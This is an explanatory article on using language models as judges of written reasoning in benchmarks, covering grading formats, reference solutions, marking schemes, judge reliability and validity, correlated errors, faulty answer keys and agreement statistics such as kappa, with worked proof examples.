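# Using a strong language model to judge the reasoning of other models in benchmarks

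## What a model judge of reasoning is asked to do

Researchers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the responses. If every problem has a short answer, such as a number, a simple program can score the responses. But a proof or a derivation has no single correct wording, so somebody has to read it. People who can read advanced mathematics or physics critically are few and expensive. Pandit, Xu and colleagues needed more than 500 hours of human labour to mark 200 model-written solutions to competition problems for *Hard2Verify* (2025). Many benchmarks therefore use a strong language model to read and score the responses. This is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model.

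A small problem from *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows why a judge reads the reasoning: find the largest constant C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b. The answer is 2, and here are two ways to reach it.

*Solution A.* A square is never negative, so (√a − √b)² ≥ 0. Multiplying out gives a + b ≥ 2√(ab), so C = 2 works for every pair. When a = b = 1 the two sides are equal, so no larger constant works. The answer is 2.

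*Solution B.* The ratio (a + b)/√(ab) is 2 for a = b = 1, 2.5 for a = 1 and b = 4, and about 3.33 for a = 1 and b = 9. The smallest value is 2, so the answer is 2.

A program that compares final answers gives both solutions full marks, but Solution B is incomplete. The pair a = b = 1 shows that C cannot exceed 2, but the solution doesn't rule out a lower ratio at some untested pair. The same method fails on a slightly different problem. For a + 4b ≥ C√(ab), the same three pairs give ratios of 5, 8.5 and about 12.33, which suggests C = 5. The right answer is 4, the ratio at a = 4, b = 1. The gap in Solution B's reasoning therefore matters to anyone who wants to predict how a model will do on the next problem.

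The *judge* is the language model that grades, and the *candidate* is the model whose work it grades. *Written reasoning* means the steps that a candidate writes before or with its answer, whether they form a proof, an explanation or a long trace of thinking. A *reference solution* is a solution known to be correct that the evaluator gives the judge for comparison. Solution A could serve as one. A *marking scheme* lists what earns or loses points. For this problem, it might give one point for showing that C cannot exceed 2 and two points for showing that 2 works for every pair. Solution B would then earn one point out of three.

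### Where the practice came from

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) traces the use of strong language models as judges to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions for chat assistants. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models and about 3,000 votes on pairs of those answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. They then had GPT-4 vote on the same pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human vote 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%.

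This result is now dated, and it concerns people's preferences between pairs of chat answers. The questions ranged from travel writing and roleplay to economics, with mathematics and reasoning making up two of the eight categories. A judge can agree with such preferences and still misjudge whether an answer is sound, as a small test in the same paper showed. On ten mathematics questions, each graded with the two answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. It did so even on an elementary problem that it could solve when given the problem alone, because the wrong solution misled it. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve each question separately first, then put that solution into the grading prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20. Although GPT-4's error rate is no guide to a judge of late 2026, even a strong judge's ability to grade proofs can't be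 inferred from how often it agrees with people's preferences in chat.

### Three forms of grading

The simplest task is to score a single solution, perhaps out of seven points or as pass or fail. This gives an absolute result ("this proof earns one point of three"), which most reasoning benchmarks need. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which has judges score student solutions against a reference answer, notes that such scoring is more sensitive than open-ended preference to logical validity, missing steps and partial credit. However, a solution that gets a seven from one judge may get a five from its successor, and Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to change more than comparisons when the judge model changes.

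In pairwise grading, the judge reads two solutions to the same problem and picks the better one or declares a tie. This requires no scale, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten candidates to 4,950 for a hundred. A worse problem for judging reasoning is that the better of two bad arguments wins. Solution B would deserve to beat a response that states "2" with no working, but that win would not be evidence that Solution B is sound.

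In the most demanding form, the candidate numbers its steps and the judge marks each one. Pandit and colleagues use this form for three separate tasks: labelling every step, deciding whether the whole solution is correct (it is only if every step is), and naming the first step that contains a mistake. They also count a step as wrong if it is derived from an earlier mistake. Results depend heavily on whether steps or whole solutions are counted. Experts marked proofs from 2025 models for the study, including Claude Sonnet 4, which got more than half of its individual steps right but produced only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72.

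The instructions for such a judge can be quite short. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) includes a prompt stating that a solution can be flawed even when its final answer is correct. The judge must look for random guessing, skipped steps, logical and arithmetic errors, and misused theorems, then report the earliest flawed step with a brief explanation. In Solution B, the judge should identify the last sentence as that step.

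### Three questions about one solution

People who say that a model "solved" a problem may mean that its answer is right, that its written argument is sound, or that it worked out the answer rather than remembering it. Evidence for one of these claims can be nearly useless for judging another.

Right answers with unsound arguments are easy to produce. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted the flaws that they found in right-answer solutions by a small model, one whose training had rewarded only final answers. Their types come with tiny illustrations:

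- computing 16/64 by cancelling the sixes, which happens to give 1/4
- checking a rule for n = 1, 2 and 3 and declaring it true for all n
- finding x = −5 where the correct value is 5, on a question that wants only |x|
- dividing by x without checking that x is not zero, when it turns out not to be
- assuming that a triangle is equilateral, when the largest one happens to be
- writing down the correct result, after some confused steps, with nothing to support it

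How often this happens depends on the candidates and on what counts as unsound. Sheng and colleagues used five judges per solution. One checked the final answer, and the other four checked for conclusions drawn from a few special cases (as in Solution B), logical gaps, unjustified approximations and calculation errors. A solution passed only if all five judges passed it, and under that rule 2025 models scored as much as 65.5 percentage points lower than they did on final answers alone. The size of that drop depends on the judges' accuracy, and the calculation judge matched human labels on only 71% of its development examples.

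Newer candidates look much better. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examines 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained an error in the reasoning. In 22 of those, the candidate repaired the error, the error concerned a side remark, or the answer did not depend on it. The other two had no valid argument for the answer. One question was which way a violin's resonance frequency moves when a mute is fitted to the bridge. The candidate correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the *amplitude* goes down. The other question was how many eigenvalues lie below 14. The candidate wrongly took two of them to be identical, but its count was still right because both, at about 11.79 and 11.85, are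 below 14.

Progress in the models surely explains part of the contrast between these two studies, and different rules for what counts as an error explain another part. Yeadon and colleagues marked a step as wrong only if it made a false claim, and let a plausible claim pass even when its proof was missing. Pandit and colleagues give no credit for a step without sufficient support. Solution B contains an unsupported statement but no false one, so it would probably pass under the physics rule and fail under the competition rule. A benchmark's report that "90% of the reasoning was sound" is hard to interpret without knowing which rule the graders followed.

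The physics data also show that a grader can score well without checking the reasoning at all. A grader that ignored the working and flagged every solution with a wrong final answer, and no others, would catch all 83 wrong-answer solutions and pass all 130 clean ones, but miss all 24 that contain an error yet reach the correct answer. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of clean ones passed) would be 0.888. The best of the eight real judges in the study, which read the full working without a reference answer, scored 0.844.

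It is harder for the judge to tell whether the candidate worked the answer out, because the judge has only the text. *Recall* means producing an answer or argument remembered from training, and *contamination* means that the test problems or their solutions were in the training data. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning as a kind of search in which both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the earlier steps found. It distinguishes reasoning from memorization, which reproduces a text almost word for word and fails when the wording changes much, and from what it calls comprehension, a looser pattern-matching that still works when the text is paraphrased. Contamination can turn a test of reasoning into a test of memorization or comprehension. The paper suggests that a model that has seen three school problems of some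 type may have to think about the fourth, while one that has seen ten thousand may only need to continue a familiar pattern.

A candidate can recall a sound argument instead of working it out. Solution A is a textbook proof that any large model has very likely seen many times. It deserves full marks for soundness, but those marks are almost no evidence that the candidate reasoned. Solution B, with its clumsy trials, may well be the more accurate record of something worked out. A candidate can also recall an answer and then write a plausible derivation around it. A judge that checks whether each step is true does not measure *faithfulness*, the degree to which written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer.

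A gap in the argument is sometimes a sign that the model recalled the answer. Mang and colleagues call sudden jumps to a correct result "Miracle Steps". They had the same small model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems on which the model had made such a jump, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of flaw. On one of the contests they used, where answers run from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would succeed about 6% of the time. They conclude that memorization is a likely contributor to the jumps. However, a network might also estimate an answer internally without writing anything down, and their test can't distinguish an estimate from a memory.

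### Reliability and validity

A judge is a measuring instrument, and two properties of instruments are easy to confuse. *Reliability* means that the judge repeats itself: given the same solution again, it returns the same grade. *Validity* means that the grade measures what it is meant to measure. (Logicians also call arguments "valid"; here the word for a good argument is "sound".)

A judge that always prefers the first of two solutions repeats its verdicts perfectly, but those verdicts carry no information about the solutions. Norman and colleagues give this hypothetical example, and they found milder versions of the same bias among 21 real judges. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 on a test of how reliably they repeated their own verdicts. But when the judges saw every pair in both orders, so that an unbiased judge would pick each position half the time, Qwen 3 8B picked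 one position about 69% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 63%.

Checking that a judge keeps its verdict when irrelevant details change is therefore only half of a test. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare a judge that has passed only this half to a thermometer stuck at one reading. To test both halves, they asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, and edited the claims. Some edits changed only the wording, while others changed the substance, for instance by turning a method that may help "in this basin" into one that helps in all basins. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the wording edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it.

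Judging proofs is a different task from judging claims against evidence, so there is no reason to expect the same 31.9% for proofs. The design is easy to apply to them, though. The grade for Solution A should stay the same when its variables are renamed and fall when the line with the square is deleted.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) borrows criteria for a valid measurement from the social sciences. The measurement should cover all relevant aspects of the concept, so a judge of soundness has to notice missing steps as well as false ones. It should correlate with other measurements of the same thing, such as expert grades. It should also predict related observable facts and support what is already known about the concept. Agreement with human graders, the usual evidence for a judge, addresses only one of these criteria.

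### What "independent" can mean

Evaluators often describe their judge as independent of the candidates, which can mean at least three things, in increasing order of strength: the judge is a different model from the candidate, it comes from a different developer, or its errors are unrelated to the candidate's, so that it is no more likely to miss the candidate's mistakes than other mistakes.

The physics study contains examples of most of these. Gemini 3.1 Pro was both a candidate and a judge, so it graded its own work for a third of the solutions. Anthropic developed both Fable 5, another judge, and the candidate Claude Opus 4.7. Grok 4.3 doesn't share a developer with any of the candidates, but that doesn't establish that its errors are unrelated to theirs.

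An evaluator wants a judge whose errors are unrelated to those of the candidate model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random choice. Overlap was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A judge that shares a candidate's mistake will tend to mark it as correct, even if the judge has no preference for its own output.

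Adding more judges does not necessarily help. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three strong judges from different developers, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on choosing the better of two responses. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. That figure is for judges' shared errors, while Kim and colleagues' is for any two models answering questions, so neither gives the rate at which a particular judge will miss a particular candidate's bad proofs. To find that rate, an evaluator needs people who know the subject to grade a sample of the same solutions.

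## What to give the judge: reference solution, marking scheme and scale

Besides the problem and the candidate's solution, an evaluator can give the judge a reference solution, a marking scheme, instructions on how strictly to apply the scheme, and a grading scale. *Blind grading* means grading with neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme. It takes the least work, because nobody has to find or write these materials for each problem.

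A small problem helps to compare the options: prove that 6 divides n³ − n for every positive whole number n. Suppose a candidate writes this.

*Solution C.* n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive whole numbers. At least one of them is even, so the product is even. For n = 3, 4, 5 and 6 the product is 24, 60, 120 and 210. Since 3 divides each of these, 3 always divides the product. If 2 and 3 both divide a number, so does 6.

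Everything in Solution C is true, but it supports the claim about 3 with only four examples. It leaves out the reason, which is that one of any three consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 3. How many points out of seven should the solution get?

### What a reference and a marking scheme add

The most direct evidence comes from *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025), which introduces ProofBench, a dataset of 435 expert-graded proofs. Three models each wrote a proof for 145 problems from six competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), its US counterpart (USAMO) and the Putnam. Experts with competition experience graded the proofs from 0 to 7. Of these proofs, 41% had two graders, whose grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Six models then graded proofs from the dataset with a reference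 solution, with a marking scheme, with both and with neither. The table gives the average distance, in points, between the judge's grade and the expert grade.

| Judge | Neither | Reference only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
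| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every judge more than the reference did. Adding the reference to the scheme reduced the error only for o3, although the increases for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were well within the margin of error. The reference also made all six judges more generous, by 0.3 to 0.8 points on average. With the scheme alone, o3 graded about 0.4 points too harshly, so adding the reference brought its average grade almost exactly to the experts' average. GPT-5 went from slightly too harsh to slightly too generous, and the other four, already too generous, became more so. Perhaps a judge gives credit to lines that resemble the reference even when they don't prove the same thing, but the study did not test this. An evaluator who has a scheme should try the judge with and without the reference on some expert-graded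 proofs, and compare the average grades as well as the average errors.

Blind grading, without a reference solution or marking scheme, causes the largest errors on weak proofs. On proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points, o3 gave 1.7 points too many on average when grading blind. On proofs that deserved 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 points fewer than it did with both materials. Blind grades therefore bunch together, making weak candidates look closer to strong ones than they are. Ma and colleagues also found that the error was tied to the judge's own ability. On problems that o3 could not solve, its blind grades were 1.4 points too high. Grading blind, it gave one Putnam proof all seven points as "essentially correct". With the reference and scheme, it identified an inequality that fails for some values and gave the proof one point.

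A judge model from late 2026 can solve many more competition problems than o3 could, so it should need less help judging answers to them. It will probably need more help again on problems that are hard for it, and evaluators need those problems to compare strong candidates.

This experiment overstates how much a marking scheme helps, because the judges received the same scheme that the experts had used. When o3 received the reference with a newly generated scheme instead, its error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 or 1.20, depending on which model wrote the new scheme. With the reference alone, it was 1.33. More than half of the scheme's benefit came from sharing the experts' conventions, such as how many points a lemma is worth. If a judge and the experts use different schemes, part of their disagreement will be about those conventions and will be little evidence of whether the judge can find mistakes.

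### Vague instructions and specific deductions

*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) gave its simplest judge a scale of general descriptions, on which 3 means partial progress, 4 substantial progress, 5 one small flaw and 6 negligible issues. On that scale, at least three grades are defensible for Solution C, so two judges who see the same gap can differ by two points. A judge could give it a 5 because the claim is true and a single sentence would repair the gap, a 3 because half of the divisibility argument is missing, or a 4 because the truth lies somewhere between.

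Here is a marking scheme for the same problem.

- 1 point for writing n³ − n as (n − 1)n(n + 1)
- 2 points for proving that the product is even
- 3 points for proving that 3 divides the product; testing particular values of n earns none of these
- 1 point for concluding that 6 divides the product because 2 and 3 do
- Charge each gap once. A gap under one item does not cost points under a later item.
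- A complete proof by another route earns 7. For an incomplete one, give credit for equivalent steps.

Solution C now earns 1 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 4 points. A judge can still misapply the scheme, but anyone who reads its item-by-item marks can find the mistake.

The rule to penalize each gap only once matters because a judge could otherwise withhold the last point too, since the conclusion relies on the unproved claim about 3. The grade would then be 3. This kind of double penalty was a common failure of ProofGrader, the best judge that Ma and colleagues assembled (o3 with both materials, run five times). A single error could prevent credit for several items and also trigger a general deduction for a major mistake, which in some cases reduced the grade of a partly correct proof to zero.

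A real marking scheme, for a USAMO 2025 problem about polynomials, splits the seven points into items worth 1, 2, 2 and 2. It takes off a point for minor gaps and gives nothing for specific examples. It also caps the score at 5 for a proof with a flawed version of the key lemma, and at 3 for one that stops after the second item. Without caps, a proof whose central step fails can still get a fairly high score from the routine work around it.

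Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote these schemes from the reference solutions, and the experts considered about 85% of them reasonable. Their comments on earlier drafts identify faults to check for. The most serious was that many schemes gave points for merely stating a lemma or formula. If the third item above were "3 points for stating that 3 divides the product", Solution C would get full marks. Several schemes also deducted points for small calculation errors, despite an instruction in the prompt not to. The schemes also tended to give partial credit for the steps of the official solution, whereas the official marking scheme for one problem gave credit for the strength of the bound proved, whatever the method.

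How strictly the judge should follow the scheme depends on the model. o3 had an error of 0.96 when it was allowed to match valid alternative steps to the scheme's items, and 1.10 when it was told to penalise any deviation. The strict instruction worked better for Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.23 against 1.34) and o4-mini (1.27 against 1.37), both of which tended to be too generous. These differences are much smaller than those between judges, or between having a scheme and not having one. A strong judge with instructions that are too strict will grade below the experts on average, as o3 did by 0.3 points. The first proofs to check for this are unusual ones that the experts graded highly.

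### When a valid proof takes another route

Another proof that 6 divides n³ − n starts at n = 1, where the value is 0. Going from n to n + 1 adds 3n(n + 1), which is a multiple of 6 because n(n + 1) is always even. So 6 divides every value. This proof doesn't involve factoring the expression or treating 2 and 3 separately.

If the proof is complete, a competent judge can check it. But if the candidate finds the increase 3n(n + 1) and stops there, a judge that has only the factoring proof for comparison has no obvious way to measure how far the candidate has got. Mahdavi and colleagues argue that fair partial credit is hard to give when a judge can't complete the candidate's own approach, even if it can solve the problem another way. They therefore collected many correct solutions to each problem from an online forum and had the judge work in five steps, with a separate call to the model for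 each.

1. Sort the reference solutions into groups that use similar ideas.
2. Find the group most similar to the candidate's solution.
3. Break the matching reference into its main ideas and the smaller steps under each.
4. Distribute seven points over the main ideas, with rules for the smaller steps.
5. Look for errors in the candidate's solution, both directly and by looking for contradictions with the reference, then apply the marking scheme.

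The grouping, analysis and marking schemes do not depend on the candidate, so the evaluator can prepare them once per problem. Only the matching and grading have to run for every solution.

The test of this workflow used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge model-written solutions to the 2025 IMO and USAMO that people had graded from 0 to 7. It excluded most of the solutions graded zero, which would otherwise have dominated the sample. The results below include quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large disagreements much more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

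| Method | Average error (points) | Quadratic weighted kappa | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call, no reference | 2.32 | 0.36 | 32% |
| Matched reference, no marking scheme | 2.27 | 0.42 | 29% |
| Five steps | 1.49 | 0.67 | 63% |
| Five steps, points for milestones | 1.26 | 0.73 | 63% |

In the last version, the scheme gives points for proving the same intermediate statements as the reference, or equivalent ones. The single-call judge was within one point less often than if it had given every solution the most common grade, which would have been within one point 56% of the time. It almost never gave a grade below 3, so it overrated poor proofs, as o3 did without materials. Averaging repeated runs of the single-call judge brought no consistent gain, so the extra computation doesn't explain the improvement.

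As in ProofBench, a reference solution without a marking scheme helped little here. It helped more on a second set of 90 solutions to IMO Shortlist problems, where kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.55 with a matched reference and to 0.70 with all five steps.

These experiments don't show how much several references improve on one, because every version that used a reference used a matched one. The case for collecting several still rests on the argument about partial credit. To check whether one reference is enough, an evaluator can look at the judge's grades for proofs that experts graded highly but that differ from the reference. If those grades are low, the benchmark needs more references, or a marking scheme with a separate list of items for each known route. Ma and colleagues used such lists and had the judge count only the best-scoring route.

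### When the reference is wrong

The last step of the five-step workflow counts a contradiction between the candidate solution and the reference as the candidate's error. The prompt used to produce the ProofBench marking schemes also has the model treat the official solution as fully correct. Both rules make sense when the reference is right, but answer keys contain mistakes.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested what happens when a reference conflicts with what the judge learned in training. They took short factual questions from four datasets and replaced the correct reference answer with a wrong one. They drew some replacements at random from other answers of the same type, so Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* became Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan. Others were plausible wrong answers written by GPT-5. Thirteen judges then marked candidates'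 answers as correct or incorrect against the reference they were given. The researchers counted a verdict as accurate if it followed the reference, even when the reference was wrong.

GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% with random replacements and from 99.1% to 77.1% with plausible ones. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 percentage points on any dataset. Size alone did not help, but training to think before answering seems to help. Qwen-3-30B lost up to 49.3 points, while its thinking version lost at most 13.8. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement matched the judge's own answer, so the judges could do the task and failed specifically because the replacement conflicted with their own answer.

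Changing the prompt helped only partly. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its loss on the science questions with random replacements from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason before giving a verdict increased the loss to 66.2 points. The inspected explanations often used the judge's own knowledge to dispute the reference.

The detailed results show that even a judge with opinions of its own usually fails a correct candidate when the key is wrong. With random wrong references on the science questions, GPT-4o rejected 85.5% of the answers that were actually true, but it also rejected 86% of those that matched the reference. GPT-5 rejected between 92% and 99% of the true answers, depending on the dataset and the type of replacement, and accepted nearly all answers that matched the false reference. An error in the key therefore also benefits candidates that make the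 same error when GPT-5 is the judge.

If 5% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong and the judge follows them as closely as GPT-5 did, a candidate that is always right will score about 95%, while one that memorised the reference answers during training could score close to 100%. Such errors can reverse the ranking of very strong candidates.

The evaluator therefore has to find errors in the references before relying on the grades, since a verdict of "incorrect" looks the same whether the candidate or the reference is wrong. Items on which several strong candidates give the same "wrong" answer are good ones to check. Kim and colleagues found that models often share mistakes, so this agreement doesn't prove that the reference is wrong, and a person who knows the subject has to decide. It also seems sensible to have a strong model check every reference before grading starts, and to allow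 the judge a third verdict, "the reference may be wrong", which sends the item to a person. Lee and colleagues tested neither measure, but an evaluator can use their swap as a check by deliberately putting false references into a few items to see which kind of judge they have.

We don't know how far these numbers apply to proofs. A faulty reference proof often reaches a true conclusion by a bad step, so the judge may find no obvious conflict. The bigger risk may be that the judge accepts the same bad step in a candidate's proof because it appears in the reference.

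### One overall grade or many criteria

A judge can read a whole marking guide and give one grade, or it can grade each criterion separately and have a program add up the results. Two recent studies appear at first to support opposite choices.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study for the policy research organisation RAND, compared several grading methods. In the simplest, the judge received one general guide and gave one grade. In another, the model o4-mini split the guide into two or three criteria with three subcriteria each, and an optimiser set their weights using artificial examples. The study tested these methods on school essays, which experts had graded from 1 to 6, and on model responses to harmful requests, graded from 0 to 3. All five judges were further from the human grades when they used the split criteria. For GPT-4.1, the average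 error rose only from 13.4% to 13.6% of the scale on essays, but from 9.8% to 23.5% on responses to harmful requests. The error on those responses was higher still, at 43.6%, when a model rewrote the guide in more detail.

Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, split their task much more finely and were pleased with the result. Their dataset, LEGIT, has about 24,000 Korean court judgments. A candidate reads the facts of a case and predicts the court's order, with its reasons. A model has turned each judgment into a tree, with the main claim at the top and the issues it depends on below, each with the court's conclusion. In one case, a beneficiary sues an insurer for payment after a death. The policy covers only accidents that are sudden, fortuitous and external, so one issue is whether the death had an external cause such as choking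 or came from an existing illness. The judge model checks whether the candidate raised each issue and whether it reached the court's conclusion. Five of the ten points are for the final order, two for raising the issues and three for deciding them correctly.

Two groups of licensed lawyers applied these trees to 44 responses, and their scores agreed closely, at 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between the lawyers and the GPT and Gemini judges was lower, between 0.62 and 0.74. The model judges were more lenient because they accepted legal concepts that were similar to the right one but not the same. They also gave each response a single score from 0 to 10, using the full court judgment as a reference, but they agreed with one another more when they used the issue trees.

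The two studies do not contradict each other, because they measured different things. RAND measured how far scores were from expert grades. The LEGIT comparison with a single score measured agreement between models, and nobody checked whether the single scores were further from the lawyers' scores. Some of the extra agreement is also easy to get, since half the points depend on whether the final order matches the court's.

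Differences between the tasks still explain much of the difference in results. An issue in a lawsuit is specific to the case and has a known answer, whereas the RAND criteria for essays were general qualities that a model had derived from a description of good writing. For harmful requests, the human grade was the number of people, out of three, who judged that the model had complied. Splitting that yes-or-no question into nine subcriteria was unlikely to bring a judge's grade closer to the human one.

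RAND also tested a task more like the legal issues. Experts had listed up to 22 items that a good answer to a biology question should contain, and the judge checked each item in a separate call for 48 answers. This reduced the error of the smaller judges, from 26.3% to 15.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 17.5% to 14.8% for GPT-4o mini. The error of the larger GPT-4.1 rose slightly, from 12.0% to 14.4%. With so few answers, only the change for Haiku is large compared with the uncertainty. On a second task, grading logs of AI agents that were trying to order DNA, separate calls made all five judges worse. Whether separate calls help therefore seems to depend on the judge's strength as well as the task.

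Ma and colleagues tried grading proofs with a two-stage judge, which first decided whether the proof was correct and listed its errors, then gave a grade in a second call. This reduced o4-mini's average error from 1.37 to 1.25 points but raised o3's from 0.96 to 1.07. For o3, repeated grading was a slightly better use of extra calls. Taking the median of five runs gave an error of 0.93, compared with an average of 0.98 for single runs.

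A judge of proofs still needs specific criteria. The scheme for Solution C lists separate items with clear answers, as the legal trees do, and a judge can apply them all in one call, as RAND's best method did. That is the sensible default for a strong judge. RAND tested no reasoning models as judges and no proofs, so anyone with a small judge or a very long list of items should try both a single call and separate calls on their own material. If separate calls are a bad choice, the totals will look wrong to an expert even where most of the individual marks look right. Typically, a proof with a false central claim would earn four or five points for its other parts.

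### The scale

The remaining choice is the grading scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the grades that twelve graduate students and six models gave the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks on subjects such as chat answers, summaries, moral choices and toxic language. The average human and model grades matched best on the 0 to 5 scale and worst on the 0 to 10 scale, although the best scale varied by benchmark.

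This is weak evidence for changing a seven-point proof scale to five points. The study included no proofs, and its judges ran without extended thinking. The graders could also use fractions on every scale, such as 3.5 out of 5, so the experiment compared numerical ranges and can't show whether fewer *levels* are better. The results also don't follow a trend that could be used to estimate how 0 to 7 would do, since 0 to 100 did better than 0 to 10. Most importantly, a marking scheme gives the points on a proof scale a meaning that bare numbers lack. Solution C gets a 4 because of what it proves. If the total were 5, somebody would have to decide again what each step is worth.

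For proofs, it is more useful to ask how many levels graders can tell apart. Mahdavi and colleagues had people grade the IMO Shortlist solutions on only four levels, because they expected eight to be less consistent and more work. The ProofBench experts used all eight grades, but when two of them differed by more than one point, they had to agree on one of four bands: 0, 1 to 3, 4 to 6, or 7. The ProofBench paper acknowledges that small differences within the middle bands can come from subjective judgement, even with a marking scheme. A benchmark therefore shouldn't give much weight to the difference when a judge gives 4 and the expert gave 5.

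Pass-or-fail grades are enough for a benchmark that reports only the share of sound proofs, but one that compares candidates on problems they rarely finish needs partial credit, and therefore a marking scheme. Even the single-call judge in *RefGrader* separated complete proofs from incomplete ones quite well, though it had trouble grading partial progress. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and used different judges to pick the best. The proofs that ProofGrader picked had an average expert grade of 4.14, close to the 4.62 that always picking the best proof would have given. Those picked by a pass-or-fail judge averaged 2.48, since such a judge gives many proofs the same grade and can't rank them any further.

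Evaluators should keep whatever scale they choose. Li and colleagues compared models' grades for chat answers and summaries across scales by converting them to a common range. The same model often graded the same item differently when only the scale had changed, so an evaluator can't safely convert a 70 out of 100 from last year's run to a 5 out of 7 in this year's.

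## Measuring the judge against human graders and correcting for its errors

To measure how often a judge is wrong, an evaluator has experts grade some of the same solutions and treats their verdicts as correct. In an invented example, experts graded 200 solutions without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: sound | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Experts: unsound | 28 | 112 | 140 |
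| Total | 82 | 118 | 200 |

The judge and the experts agree on 54 + 112 = 166 of the 200 solutions, so exact agreement is 0.83. But a judge that rejected every solution without reading it would reach 0.70, because 140 of the 200 are unsound.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. The experts accept 30% of the solutions and the judge accepts 41%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 0.30 × 0.41 = 12.3% of the solutions and both would reject 0.70 × 0.59 = 41.3%. Chance agreement is the sum of the two, 0.536. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the judge covers:

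κ = (0.83 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536) ≈ 0.63

The judge that rejects everything has a kappa of 0.

Neither number shows which kind of mistake the judge makes, so the evaluator needs two separate rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of sound solutions that the judge accepts, here 54/60 = 0.90. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of unsound solutions that it accepts, here 28/140 = 0.20. (Statisticians often use *specificity* instead, which is 1 minus the false acceptance rate, or 0.80.) The judge wrongly accepts 28 solutions and wrongly rejects 6, so it accepts 41% of the solutions when only 30% are sound. About a third of the solutions it accepts are unsound.

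*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) works out how far a score can be off for a given level of agreement. With 83% agreement, a score can be up to 17 percentage points too high or too low, and it is off by the full 17 when all the mistakes are of one kind. A judge that overrates one candidate by 17 points and underrates another by 17 can hide a true difference of up to 34 points. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so agreement would have to be above 99% for each of them to guarantee the right order. These figures describe the worst case, which agreement alone can't rule out.

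Another drawback of kappa is that it changes with the proportion of sound solutions. A judge with the same sensitivity and false acceptance rate would have a kappa of 0.70 if half of the solutions were sound, but 0.25 if only 5% were. A low kappa on a very hard benchmark may therefore be due to the benchmark rather than the judge. Publishing all four counts from the table is best, because readers can compute any of these statistics from them.

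### Grades on a scale

Ordinary kappa treats a 6 instead of a 7 as no better than a 0 instead of a 7. Quadratic weighted kappa squares the distance between the two grades:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference between judge and expert) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

To get the chance figure, one pairs every grade from the judge with every grade from the experts, even when the two grades belong to different solutions. Many textbooks first divide each squared difference by the largest possible one, which is 49 on a scale from 0 to 7, so a one-point error has a weight of 1/49 and a seven-point error a weight of 1. The division doesn't change kappa, but it makes it easy to see that one seven-point error counts as much as 49 one-point errors.

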